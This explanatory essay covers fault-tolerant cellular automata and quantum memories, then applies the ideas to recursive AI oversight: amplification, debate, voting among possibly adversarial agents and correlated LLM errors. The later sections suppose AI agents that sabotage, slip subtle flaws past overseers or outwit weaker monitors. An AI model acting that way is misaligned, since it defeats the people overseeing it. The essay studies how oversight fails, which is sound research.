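| What the faults change | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
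| Data | One copy of the larger cell's state is wrong | A vote among the copies |
| Structure, in a way that neighbours can detect | A cell's address doesn't fit with those next to it | Cells in conflict become vacant, and neighbours rebuild them |
| The program for the larger cell's rule | A colony begins to simulate some other rule | Cells don't store the program at all |
| Structure, in a way that neighbours can't detect | A complete colony appears in the wrong place | The misplaced colony counts as a legitimate cell one level up |

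Gács's automaton repairs detectable structural damage by destroying cells and then rebuilding. A vacant cell is refilled once it can take a state consistent with its neighbours. If a gap is small, the colony around it heals. If it is too large to heal promptly, it grows until nothing remains of the colony, and a neighbouring colony can then grow a new one in the empty space. Clearing away the old colony matters because its fragments would get in the way of a new one. One of the hardest parts of Gács's proof shows that, once new faults stop, every remaining cell soon belongs to a complete colony.

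Undetectable damage is harder to deal with. Suppose faults wipe out two adjacent colonies and put a single new one in the middle of the gap, half a colony's width out of line. Every cell in the new and surviving colonies agrees with its neighbours within its own colony. Where two colonies meet, nothing shows which of them is misplaced. Gács compares damage that looks locally healthy to viruses and cancer.

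The misplaced colony's own cells must take part in removing it, because they do whatever the rule specifies. Gács therefore extends the rule for larger cells to also cover cells that are out of line or have gaps between them. The larger cells can then correct the misplacement as they would any other damage.

### Why the cells don't store a program

A universal automaton can imitate any other automaton by looking up its rule in a table. A colony could likewise store the larger cell's rule in a table on a separate track. But if faults changed the table, the colony would accurately simulate the wrong larger cell, and the next level would no longer be a slightly noisy version of the intended automaton.

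Gács instead builds the simulation into the transition function, the fixed rule that determines every small cell's next state. By assumption, faults can change a cell's state but not its transition function, so they can't alter the instructions for repair. Noise can't alter the instructions in Tsirelson's design either, but those instructions vary by place and time step. In Gács's automaton, every cell follows the same transition function at every step. Which part of the function a cell applies depends on its address and age, which noise can corrupt and the automaton constantly repairs.

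The automaton can still run any program. A program for an ordinary computation is part of the data, and the hierarchy protects it like other data. Gács found it surprising that in one dimension, merely keeping one bit seems to require all the organisation needed for reliable computation in general. Once that organisation exists, a line of N cells can also store N symbols instead of one bit. The probability that a given symbol is wrong after t steps is at most

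d·ε + t·ε^h(N), where h(N) = N^(c/log log N),

and c and d are constants. The first term covers recent faults that the automaton hasn't repaired yet. The second covers the collapse of the whole hierarchy, and it becomes negligible for any given t if the line is long enough.

The 2001 version also works without a common clock. Gács starts from a scheme called marching soldiers, in which each cell counts its updates and stores its previous state. A cell waits whenever a neighbour's count is behind its own, so neighbours never get more than one update apart. If a neighbour is one update ahead, the cell uses that neighbour's previous state. The order in which cells update therefore doesn't affect the result. Faults can corrupt the counts too, so the full automaton needs elaborate rules to bring them back into agreement.

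### Growing the hierarchy from nothing

Most of these results assume that the line starts with every level of the hierarchy already in place. Gács also constructed an automaton that doesn't need this starting structure if the information to be stored fits into a single cell. All the cells start in the same state, and the hierarchy forms by itself. Small cells gather into colonies, and the larger cells they simulate gather into larger colonies. At any moment, different regions of the line have different levels of organisation, and the level generally rises with time. The process needs randomness, so each cell also gets the result of a coin toss at every update.

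The automaton is most vulnerable while it is still organising itself. On an infinite line, the probability that a cell gives the wrong output at time t is at most a constant times

ε + min(t²ε, t^(−0.4)).

Early on, t²ε is small because few faults have happened yet. Later, t^(−0.4) is small because the necessary levels have almost certainly formed. The bound is weakest between these periods. If ε is 10⁻¹², the bound peaks at 1% times the constant after about 100,000 steps, then falls to about 0.0016% times the constant after a trillion steps.

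This removes the need for a prepared hierarchy, but only for small inputs. A large input has to differ from cell to cell, so someone still has to encode it into the starting state.

### How large are the cells?

A cell under Toom's rule holds one bit. Balasubramanian and colleagues cite a rough estimate from Gray's reader's guide to Gács's paper that each cell of Gács's automaton needs between 2²⁴ and 2⁴⁰⁰ states, or 24 to 400 bits. The automaton is so complicated that very few people have tried to run it.

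In *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton*, Masumori, Sinapayen and Ikegami (2024) programmed part of a simpler version of Gács's automaton, taken from Gray's guide. Each cell responds to five neighbours on either side. Their cells had 293 bits, their colonies had 271 cells, and a work period lasted 34,688 steps. They implemented the rules that repair addresses and ages, but not the simulation of larger cells.

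These rules use the borders of colonies to give repairs a direction, which a bare line of 0s and 1s lacks. A cell normally corrects its address and age by a vote among its five neighbours on the right. If it detects an inconsistency, it raises a flag and uses the neighbours on its left instead. The flag spreads leftwards until it reaches the colony's border. An island of damaged cells shrinks from its left side, and even if new faults push its right side outwards, the island doesn't cross the border.

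Masumori and colleagues replaced the contents of randomly chosen cells with random bits for 500 steps, then stopped the noise. When they changed 5% of the cells at each step, nearly all the damage disappeared within one step. At 50%, damaged regions grew for a while but vanished after the noise stopped. At 60%, the automaton no longer returned to its original state. In some of those runs, the addresses ended up in the right order but shifted along the line, and no cell could detect this structural damage.

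These percentages aren't comparable with the limits found for Toom's rule, because the noise lasted for less than 2% of one work period and the automaton recovered only after the noise stopped. Gács's theorem covers only noise below some positive level, although Masumori and colleagues describe his automaton as stable against any amount of noise. Testing the theorem would require running at least two levels of the hierarchy under continuous noise.

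They also found mistakes in Gray's guide. One rule required a cell to use its absolute position, which it cannot obtain, and two other rules depended on each other's results. They corrected both mistakes. A third mistake affects the simulation of larger cells, where a rule needs information from a cell that is out of range. They saw no easy way to fix this in Gray's version, but Gács's original doesn't have the problem.

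The theory is also incomplete, since nobody knows how many times Gács's automaton switches between keeping and losing information as the noise gets stronger. *A perturbed cellular automaton with two phase transitions for the ergodicity* (2025) uses it as a component of an automaton that switches at least twice.

### A quantum memory without a central decoder

In 2024, Balasubramanian and colleagues adapted Tsirelson's hierarchy to the toric code, a version of the surface code on a grid whose opposite edges are joined. Although the code is two-dimensional, a chain of errors in it shows up only at its two ends, as an island on a line shows up only at its two edges. Toom's rule therefore doesn't carry over directly. Theorists had already adapted that rule to a four-dimensional toric code, where the failed checks form closed loops that a local rule can shrink.

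Tsirelson's cells read their own bits, which would destroy quantum data. Balasubramanian and colleagues first rewrote his operations so that the cells check only whether neighbouring bits agree. To swap two bits, for example, the automaton checks whether they differ and, if so, flips both. This turns 01 into 10, or 10 into 01, without revealing which it started with. The majority vote becomes a sequence of five such steps.

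In two dimensions, the basic repair acts on a 3 × 3 patch of cells and takes 48 steps. At each step, the automaton measures checks in a small neighbourhood and flips qubits according to the results. The repair either cancels the failed checks in the patch or moves them to the corners, where they lie on a coarser grid. The next level does the same on 9 × 9 patches, the one after that on 27 × 27, and so on.

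The automaton discards each measurement result after a fixed number of steps, so it does not need a reliable classical computer. Even after a very long run, one final measurement of all the qubits is enough to recover the stored information, whereas standard methods also need a history of earlier checks. The automaton's measurements remove entropy too, though resetting ancillas could do this instead.

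The noise cannot affect the schedule. Each site has a read-only memory that lists its operations, and the size of this memory grows with the logarithm of the grid's width. All sites must also act in unison. Balasubramanian and colleagues made the instructions constant in time by adding a third dimension, though the instructions still differ from place to place. They stack many toric codes and move them through the stack, so that each layer always performs the same part of the schedule on whichever code is passing through.

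They proved that the probability of failure falls with the grid's width L in the same general way as on Tsirelson's line, but their estimate of the rate is very cautious. On the line, each new level squares the error rate, up to a constant. In their proof, the toric code may need as many as 34 levels to achieve this once, which would make the grid 3³⁴, or about 17 quadrillion, times wider. Tentative simulations, in which the threshold was at most about 0.01%, suggest that two or three levels are enough. Lake's 2025 decoder, in which messages passed through the grid draw failed checks together, has a threshold of about 1.5%, but this depends on its noiseless bits.

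### One rule for every qubit

Balasubramanian and colleagues left open whether a quantum automaton could follow one rule everywhere, as Gács's does. *Quantum Memory and Autonomous Computation in Two Dimensions* (Dünnweber, Styliaris and Trivedi, 2026) answered this with a design that combines Gács's self-simulation with Toom's rule. The design applies the same local operation at every site of a flat grid and at every step, and needs no measurements or classical computer.

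Each site holds quantum data and ordinary control values, which record the site's position within its block, the current step of the block's work period, and part of a program. The fixed operation uses these values to select which step of an error-correction scheme to perform at that site. Faults can corrupt the control values, so each site repairs them with a version of Toom's rule that allows for the expected differences between neighbours. For example, if the eastern neighbour records column 5, that counts as a vote that the site is in column 4.

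The blocks then simulate larger sites that follow the same rule. It isn't obvious that a rule can simulate itself this way, because a more complicated rule needs larger blocks and longer work periods, larger blocks have longer addresses, and longer addresses complicate the rule further. Dünnweber and colleagues show that these requirements grow slowly enough for some finite block size and work period to satisfy them all.

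The blocks in Dünnweber and colleagues' two-dimensional design store a program, which Gács's one-dimensional colonies avoid. The second dimension makes this possible because Toom's rule can repair a block's program from the copies in neighbouring blocks. On a line, damaged structure and programs are much harder to check against their surroundings. Dünnweber and colleagues expect a one-dimensional version to be considerably more complicated, and they leave it open.

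They prove that below some threshold, the memory's lifetime grows without limit as the grid gets larger. The automaton can also run any quantum computation encoded in its starting state, and the extra qubits and time grow only as a power of a logarithm. Unlike Gács's self-organising automaton, it has to start with the hierarchy already in place. The proof also assumes that all sites update together. Dünnweber and colleagues describe a version without a common clock, based on the marching soldiers scheme, but they haven't yet fully proved that it works.

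## What do machines with no trusted part still take for granted?

Toom's and Gács's automata need no voter, controller or schedule outside the grid, but their guarantees still require faults to be temporary, rare and nearly independent, and heat to be able to leave every cell. Someone also has to prepare the starting state and read the result.

### Cells that never recover

Gács calls it essential that faults are transient, meaning they can change a cell's state but never its transition function. A cell that has just failed can therefore help with repairs at the next step.

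Under Toom's rule, one permanently wrong cell can cause errors across a large area if the noise pushes other cells towards the same wrong value. In the diagram, north is at the top, 0s surround a block of 1s, and the cell marked P is stuck at 1.

```
block        new fault    1 step later  2 steps later
. . . . .    . . . . .    . . . . .     . . . . .
. . 1 1 P    . 1 1 1 P    . 1 1 1 P     . 1 1 1 P
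. . 1 1 1    . . 1 1 1    . 1 1 1 1     . 1 1 1 1
. . 1 1 1    . . 1 1 1    . . 1 1 1     . 1 1 1 1
```

Toom's rule would normally correct the block's northeastern corner first, but P is in that corner and can't change. Every other cell in the block has at least one wrong neighbour to its north or east, so the cell and that neighbour form a majority that keeps it wrong. A fault just west of the top row then becomes permanent too, because that cell has a 1 to its east. The cell below it now has 1s to its north and east, so it also turns to 1, and the error spreads down the whole west side. A fault just south of the right-hand column adds a new row in the same way.

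Suppose one cell in a million is stuck at 1, and every other cell has a one-in-a-million chance at each step of an ordinary fault that sets it to 1. Most cells have a stuck cell within 1,000 rows and columns to their northeast, and the block of wrong cells around a stuck cell gains a row and a column about once every million steps. More than half of the grid is therefore wrong within about a billion steps. Toom's theorem guarantees that, without the stuck cells, the same biased noise does little harm if its rate is low enough.

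Stuck cells violate the theorem's condition on noise. If ε is 1%, the condition requires that a given cell fail at all of 100 given steps with probability at most 10⁻²⁰⁰. If 1% of cells are stuck, that probability is at least 1%. Toom's proof relies on a long-lived error needing many separate faults, but one stuck cell can produce all of them.

McCann and Pippenger (2012), in *Fault Tolerance in Cellular Automata at Low Fault Rates*, worked out which regular grids can withstand stuck cells when every cell takes an ordinary majority vote among its neighbours. The simplest cases are infinite trees. A tree in which each cell has three neighbours tolerates transient faults but not stuck cells. If transient faults ever make every cell on a path between two cells stuck at the wrong value wrong at once, each cell on the path has two wrong neighbours out of three, so they all stay wrong. Every cell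 almost certainly lies on some such path, so every cell eventually ends up wrong.

With five neighbours per cell, the tree tolerates both kinds of fault. If a cell is wrong but has not suffered a fault itself, at least three of its neighbours were wrong one step earlier, and at least two of those lie further out in the tree. Each of those two either suffered a fault or had at least two wrong neighbours further out, so the causes of an error can be traced outwards along branches that never return to the same cell. More than half of the cells traced this way must be faulty, and a stuck cell counts only once.

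The regular grids that pass this test all belong to hyperbolic geometry, not the flat plane, and the number of cells within a given distance grows exponentially. Ordinary space has no room for so many cells close together, so a machine built this way would need longer and longer wires, as von Neumann's bundles did. The three-dimensional relative of Toom's rule that tolerates both kinds of fault avoids this problem.

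Permanent faults defeat every design whose cells form a line. Each cell in Gács's automaton communicates only with its immediate neighbours, so one stuck cell cuts the line in two. If one cell in a million is stuck, the line splits into pieces of about a million cells on average, and each piece eventually loses its data because it is finite. A longer reach would let cells communicate past a single stuck cell, but for any fixed reach, an infinite line contains runs of stuck cells long enough to block it.

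If each gate in von Neumann's circuits acts only once, it makes no difference whether a broken gate would have recovered. *Fault Tolerance in Cellular Automata at High Fault Rates* therefore treats such circuits as unsuitable for studying how faults in one component are related over time.

Quantum computers can also work around some permanent damage. Strikis, Benjamin and Brown (2021), in *Quantum computing is scalable on a planar array of qubits*, prove a threshold theorem for a flat array in which a fixed share of the qubits is broken from the start. The machine compensates for large dead regions by measuring checks that involve many qubits. But a dead qubit is inactive, unlike a stuck cell, which keeps voting for the wrong value. Planning the checks also requires a map of the dead regions, which then serves as a fixed reference.

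### Rare faults and random timing

Toom's condition allows some correlation between faults, and Gács uses a version of it for his own automaton. He suggests imagining an adversary who chooses the faults within this limit. The adversary may react to the current state of the grid and target the most important cells, but can rarely corrupt many chosen cells at once.

Dünnweber and colleagues use a similar condition for their quantum automaton, and also allow faults to influence one another through a shared environment whose state depends on earlier events. None of these conditions covers a common cause of faults across the whole machine, and adding cells could not make the machine's stored information last much beyond the first such event.

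The three-dimensional machine relies on a common clock, which Gács calls unrealistic for arbitrarily large arrays. His later automaton and Gray's version of Toom's rule have no common clock, but they assume that each cell updates at random times, independently of its neighbours. Gács points out that this is a much stronger assumption than letting an adversary choose the order of updates. An adversary could prevent a cell from ever updating, which would have the same effect as a permanent fault.

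### Where the entropy goes

Neither Toom's nor Gács's automaton has a stock of ancillas, but noise still adds entropy to their cells. If each cell has a 1% chance of flipping at each step, a grid of a million cells in a known state gains about 80,000 bits of entropy in one step. To stay in nearly the same condition, the grid must remove about that much entropy at every step.

Toom's automaton corrects errors by overwriting cells. Under Toom's rule, a grid of 0s with a single 1 becomes all 0s, and a grid of all 0s stays the same, so the resulting grid doesn't show whether there was an error or where it was. In a quantum computer, the ancillas would hold that record until a reset erased it, whereas a cell in Toom's automaton takes the vote and erases the record in a single update. As in von Neumann's gates, the newly written state takes the place of a fresh ancilla, provided that the machine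 has power and can release heat. Taati (2021), in *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything*, traces the link between erasing information and giving off heat to the physicist Rolf Landauer.

Taati also considers an infinite grid whose cells can't erase anything because they follow a reversible rule, with random noise in every cell after each step. He proves that a region n cells wide becomes indistinguishable from coin tosses after a number of steps proportional to log n. For cells with two states and a flip rate of 1%, the noise closes at least 2% of the gap between a region's entropy and its maximum at every step. The rule can move entropy out across the region's edge, but a large region has too little edge for its volume to offset the noise this way.

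Aharonov and colleagues had found a similar limit for circuits with a finite number of bits. Taati showed that even an unlimited number of cells doesn't help, because the neighbouring regions fill with entropy too.

Irreversibility alone is not enough either. Taati's theorem also covers irreversible rules under which every pattern on the grid has at least one predecessor. Such a rule never turns two patterns that differ in only finitely many cells into the same pattern, so it can't remove every effect of a finite group of errors.

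*Positive-rate PCA and IPS with stationary Bernoulli measures are rapidly forgetful* (Marcovici and Taati, 2026) extends the result to a wider class of noisy automata, with or without a common clock. In this class, cells that start as independent random draws from a particular distribution keep the same statistics after every update. These automata all forget their starting state exponentially fast, in any number of dimensions. Marcovici and Taati were motivated partly by an apparent trade-off in physical computers between avoiding heat and resisting noise.

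The quantum automata have a similar outlet for entropy. *A local automaton for the 2D toric code* uses measurements, and Dünnweber and colleagues include a reset among the basic operations of their fixed rule. Each site's own physics supplies fresh qubits, so nobody has to deliver them from outside, but every site must stay in contact with an environment that keeps absorbing entropy.

Gács objects to three-dimensional machines of unlimited size because of the heat they would have to shed. Each cell performs an irreversible correction every few steps on average, so it gives off heat steadily. Doubling the width of a cube of cells doubles the heat that has to pass through each unit of its surface area. Flat machines avoid this problem because every cell can lose heat directly through its top or bottom.

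In the machine built by Gács and Reif, the heat that each outer face has to pass grows without limit as the task grows, but only logarithmically. To simulate a million cells for a trillion steps, the machine needs a bar a million cells long and about 60 by 60 cells across, leaving out a constant factor. Each slice has 3,600 cells and 240 outer faces, so each face has to pass the heat of 15 cells. A run a thousand times longer needs a bar 70 cells wide, which raises this to 17.5.

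### Size, input and output

A finite machine can last longer only if someone makes it larger, and adding cells helps only if the machine's rule can preserve information. Gács shows that if the infinite version of an automaton forgets its starting state, enlarging the finite version soon stops making its memory last longer.

The designer usually has to know in advance how long the task will take, because a longer computation must run at a higher level of Gács's hierarchy, where faults are rarer. Gács sketches a method that removes this requirement by starting the computation at a level suited to the size of the input and moving it up one level after a set number of steps, before a fault at the current level becomes likely. However, a finite line eventually runs out of levels.

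The starting state can be very simple. Under Toom's rule, someone can store a bit just by setting every cell to the same value. Dünnweber and colleagues need a much more elaborate state, which a separate circuit has to prepare in a number of steps that grows only as a power of a logarithm. They leave open whether their automaton could build the hierarchy by itself, as Gács's can for small inputs. The main obstacle is that construction would create and spread too many errors unless it went more slowly than error correction in the finished regions.

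Reading the result can be almost as simple. In Gács's 2001 design, the answer to a computation appears in a known cell and doesn't change afterward. Until then, a reader finds the output undefined. But recent faults can affect that cell. As with Toom's rule, a reader who wants more certainty has to compare several cells, and the answer can then be no more reliable than the voter that compares them.

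The table lists what each scheme uses up (its supplies), what must stay unchanged (its references), and what people or other machines must do at the start and end. The division into supplies and references does not come from the schemes' designers.

| Scheme | Fresh supply | Fixed reference | Outside help at the start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's bundles | Power that drives each gate's output to a definite value | The wiring diagram | Put the input on every wire; read the proportion of wires switched on |
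| Standard quantum error correction | Newly reset ancillas | The program of an error-free classical controller | Prepare the encoded data; interpret the final measurements |
| Toom's rule | A newly written state in every cell, with an outlet for heat | The transition rule and its shared north and east; a common clock in the original version | Set all cells to the same value; compare many cells |
| Tsirelson's automaton | Newly written states after each vote, with an outlet for heat | The schedule of operations for each place and time; a common clock | Set all cells to the same value; take repeated votes in threes without error |
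| Gács's automaton | A newly written state in every cell, with an outlet for heat | The transition function, which includes the instructions for simulating larger cells | Encode the hierarchy, except for small inputs; look in the right cells |
| Local toric-code decoder | Measurements or resets that remove entropy | The read-only schedule at each site; a common clock | Prepare the encoded qubits; measure them all and decode the results |

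## How is recursive oversight of AI supposed to become more reliable?

The components in recursive oversight are people and AI models instead of gates or cells, and together they are meant to judge work that none of them could judge alone. Between 2016 and 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to make such a group more capable in every round, and a separate procedure to stop its errors from growing.

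Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe the first part, which they call iterated amplification. They intend it for tasks that people can neither demonstrate nor grade on their own, such as designing a city's transit system. Each round goes as follows:

1. A person receives a question and thinks of a smaller question that would help to answer it.
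2. A copy of the current AI model answers the smaller question. The person asks several more, then combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
3. A new version of the model learns to give the group's final answer directly, without the steps in between. This is called distillation.
4. The new version replaces the old one as the person's assistant.

Christiano's essay *Capability amplification* (2016) illustrates the first two steps. Someone asks whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, and the model can't answer directly. But it can explain how chemists measure solubility and state that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. The person can then work out that sugar is about six times as soluble.

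At first the model answers at random, so the person does no better with its help than alone. Once the model has learned to answer simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which the model then learns to answer too. If all goes well, the final model behaves roughly like an enormous team of copies of the person. If every answer draws on the answers to ten smaller questions, seven rounds correspond to a team of more than a million copies.

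### Where the human comes in

In each round, the person chooses the smaller questions and decides how to combine the answers. No outside score defines a good answer, so only those choices define the goal of the training. Comparing two transit designs, for example, requires deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to weigh one benefit against another. The model has to learn these value judgements from the person while it learns the task.

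A person would be far too slow to take part in every training example, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model to imitate the person's choices, and it takes the person's place in most of them. The person still has to answer some questions throughout training, because the assistant's answers change as it improves and the second model must learn how the person would respond to the new ones.

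Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small computing problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-written program took the person's place, so the tests don't show whether people can break down real tasks this way. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split up a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

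The experiments also showed sources of error. Accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting, because one correct answer at a higher level requires several correct answers below it. The model was also always a little less accurate than the group it was imitating. However, the program had one reliable resource: it could look up basic facts, such as whether two points were directly connected, and always got the right answer. In fault-tolerance terms, these facts were a trusted part, although Christiano and colleagues don't make this comparison.

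In debate, a related method, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge then decides between them. The judge doesn't have to break the problem down, because the debaters bring up the points that matter, but a wrong verdict rewards the wrong debater. The judge is therefore in a similar position to the last voter in von Neumann's circuits. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards.

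### Three agents and a vote

Combining many calls to a model makes the group more capable, but each call is another chance to fail. If ten copies each behave badly 1% of the time, and one bad answer is enough to spoil the result, the group fails 9.6% of the time. If every round multiplied the failure rate by ten, a model that initially failed once in a billion times would be useless after nine rounds.

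Long chains of real work show a similar decline. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 language models on documents from 52 professional fields. Every edit came with a second instruction to undo it, so any remaining difference from the original counted as damage. Three leading models of spring 2026 lost an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 interactions, equivalent to a steady loss of about 1.4% per interaction.

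In 2016, Christiano gave the name "reliability amplification" to the task of reversing this decline by combining agents that usually behave well into a group that fails much less often. He calls an agent benign if it behaves acceptably on every input. A source of agents is ε-close to benign if, roughly speaking, each agent drawn from it is benign with probability 1 − ε and an adversary otherwise. (The exact definition requires the source's distribution to be within a total variation distance of ε from a benign one, which means that the probabilities the two distributions give to any event differ by at most ε.) The task is to use such a source to build another that is about as capable but δ-close to benign, with δ much smaller than ε.

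In Christiano's scheme, three agents drawn from the source discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it finds acceptable (approval voting). The proposal with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random.

If all three agents are benign, the result is good. If two or more are adversaries, the group fails, but the probability of this is only about 3ε². The important case is a single adversary among the three, which has a probability of about 3ε. If the group chose at random in this case, it would pick the adversary's proposal a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would be about ε, the same as without the vote.

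The benign agents must therefore recognise good proposals better than chance. If they always recognise them, each good proposal gets at least two votes and the bad one gets only the adversary's vote, so the failure rate falls to about 3ε². If a single adversary still wins in a fraction r of cases, the failure rate is about 3εr + 3ε². With ε at 1% and r at 10%, the failure rate is 0.33%, an improvement by a factor of three, compared with a factor of 33 under perfect recognition.

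### How agents differ from logic gates

Christiano compares this scheme with the ordinary practice of running a computation three times and taking the majority result, and finds that agents make the problem harder in several ways.

Sound copies of a circuit all return the same answer, but sound agents may give different ones. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one of the 100 at random. If the agents can't recognise one another's answers as good, no vote can push the failure rate below 1%.

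A series of decisions is harder still. Three agents planning a large piece of software might each have a different design in mind. When they vote for one agent's first step, they commit to a plan that only that agent fully understands. If that agent later fails, the other two can't take over. Christiano's solution requires the agents to build a shared version of the plan that any of them could continue. Gács's colonies have an easier task because their three copies of a larger cell's state are in the same format, so the colony can vote on them position by position.

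The agents also need roughly equal abilities. An adversary can decide which of the two good proposals wins by voting for it. If the adversary is no cleverer than the other agents, they can offset this by favouring the better proposal. But a much cleverer adversary could choose the one with a flaw too subtle for the others to notice. Christiano doubts that any scheme would work for two friendly humans and a malicious superintelligence. The adversary in Gács's model can also choose its targets, but it can't make sound cells break their rule.

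Engels and colleagues model oversight, and in their examples it succeeds less than 52% of the time when the system being overseen is 400 Elo points stronger than the original overseer. In chess, a player with that advantage would be expected to score about 91%.

Finally, agents that have to criticise one another's proposals within a fixed time limit have less time to think about their own, so the discussion that makes the group more reliable also makes it somewhat less capable. Three redundant circuits, by comparison, cost three times as much as one, but each works as well as before. The scheme also assumes that ordinary code counts the agents' votes correctly.

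### Can reliability keep up with capability?

Capability amplification makes the system more able but less reliable, and reliability amplification does the reverse. Christiano gives a condition under which the two together improve both:

Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

One step of capability amplification adds Δ′ to the system's capability and multiplies its failure rate by R′. One step of reliability amplification subtracts Δ from its capability and divides its failure rate by R. The left side of the formula is the capability gained per unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability given up per unit of reliability regained. The formula uses logarithms because successive steps multiply the failure rate, whereas changes in capability add up.

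Suppose a capability step adds three units of capability and makes failures ten times as common, while a reliability step removes one unit of capability and makes failures five times as rare. With logarithms to base 10, the left side is 3 and the right side is about 1.4, so progress is possible. For example, one capability step followed by two reliability steps adds one unit of capability and cuts failures to 40% of their previous rate. But if each reliability step removed 2.5 units, the right side would be about 3.6, and no mixture of the two steps would improve both capability and reliability.

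Christiano considered the condition quite plausible but far from certain. It is easiest to meet if benign agents always recognise good proposals. A vote then reduces ε to about 3ε², so R is about 1/(3ε) and grows as failures become rarer. Any system that starts out reliable enough can then make progress. If the agents sometimes fail to recognise good proposals, R has an upper limit that depends on r. With r at 10%, for example, a vote can reduce the failure rate by a factor of at most about 3.3.

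### Ten calls and a three-way vote

The following idealised example does not come from Christiano or any other source. Suppose that a group makes ten calls to a model and fails if any of them fails. If the model's failure rate is ε, the group's is about 10ε. Three such groups then vote, and the vote fails if at least two of them have failed. A new model learns to imitate the winning answers perfectly. Its failure rate is about

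3 × (10ε)² = 300ε².

This has the same form as the 21p² for Steane's code, with a threshold of 1/300, or about 0.33%. The first two rows of the table show what happens on either side of the threshold. In the last two, each round also adds errors that voting can't remove.

| Starting failure rate | Errors added in each round | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
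| 0.1% | None | 0.03% | 0.0027% | 0.00002% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.75% | 1.7% | 8.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.069% | 0.064% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.13% | 0.15% | 0.17% |

Christiano points out that the whole process can only become as reliable as the human and the learning procedure allow. The same human, or a model trained to imitate that human, takes part in all three groups. If the human makes the same mistake in all three, the vote approves it. The new model is trained after the vote, so nothing in that round can outvote the errors that training introduces. In the next round, every copy of the model may share those errors.

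With 0.05% of such errors per round, the failure rate in the example settles at about 0.061%, however many rounds follow. Von Neumann's repeated votes behave similarly, settling at an error rate slightly above that of a single voter. But if each round adds more than one error in 1,200, or about 0.083%, the failure rate never settles. In the last row of the table, it rises slowly for several rounds, then reaches 1.7% in the twelfth. Good results in the early rounds would therefore not show that the process was stable.

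Human errors matter most on tasks where only humans can check the answer. On its Alignment Science Blog, the AI company Anthropic cites Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that an automated researcher could be dangerous on such tasks because flawed human judgement would let its errors pass.

### Inputs that defeat every copy

The example also assumes that the three groups fail independently. In Christiano's definition, failure depends on which agent the source happens to supply, not on the question. Christiano describes a person who feels an urge to destroy the world on one day in a million. A second person is very unlikely to feel the same urge on the same day, so a group can restrain the first.

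But some inputs might make almost every copy fail. For example, a clever enough argument for sabotaging the project might convince all ten members of a group. If a particular question makes each agent fail 90% of the time, a majority of three fails 97% of the time, so voting makes failure slightly more likely. In fault-tolerance theory, such an input is a common cause of failure, like a power failure across the whole of Toom's grid.

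Christiano treats this as a separate problem, called security amplification. He proposes making harmful inputs much harder to find by breaking each input into pieces so small that no agent sees a whole attack. For example, a certain phrase might make every copy of a model misbehave. If each copy sees only one word, or a description of how two parts of a sentence relate, the group might understand the sentence without any member reading the phrase. Christiano hoped that repeating the process would make the simplest successful attack more complicated each time.

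This only works if the smallest pieces are safe. Christiano suggests testing them on people, and estimates that ten testers spending 30 seconds per question could get through about two million questions a year. Christiano would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions contained no attack on a careful person, but would not feel safe assuming the same of 10³⁰ questions.

Splitting up inputs also makes some tasks harder to do well. A group in which nobody reads a whole sentence, for example, will translate it less well than one good translator would. Christiano later added that this method can't work on its own, though he still considered the basic approach plausible. Even if it did work, it would remove only weaknesses inherited from the human, not those that training introduced.

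### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Copies of one trained model have the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so a defect in the weights affects every copy. The copies differ only in the random choices they make while producing text. Researchers have measured how much shared defects matter by having language models vote on questions with known answers.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on 198 difficult science questions, comparing single answers with majority votes among 64 answers. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other. But it made a correct answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for the first model and 65.7% for the second. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote among three answers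 is right 35% of the time, and a vote among 63 is right only about 5% of the time. Average accuracy still rose because voting helped a great deal on a few questions.

A stronger model needs the vote less often, but its remaining errors may be more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two models that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, using the same weights. With reasoning, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model. But across all five question sets, the average share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. On that mathematics set, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors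 with or without reasoning. On the other four sets, voting removed about 16% of the errors with reasoning and 9% without.

The obvious remedy is to use different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, asking them whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. To measure how much independent evidence they provided, Kohli used the formula

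effective votes = k/(1 + (k−1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and φ at 0.391, the result is about 2.2 votes. However many similar judges joined the panel, it could never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72% of the items, almost the same as its best member. Kohli estimates that it would have been right on about 94% if its members' errors had been independent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these cases may reflect ambiguous sentences. But the items' difficulty explained only a small part of the gap.

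More accurate models still made correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On average, the models chose the better of two answers 92% of the time. A majority vote raised this to 93.3%, but it would have reached about 98% if their errors had been independent. On a second set of questions, about safety, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average model.

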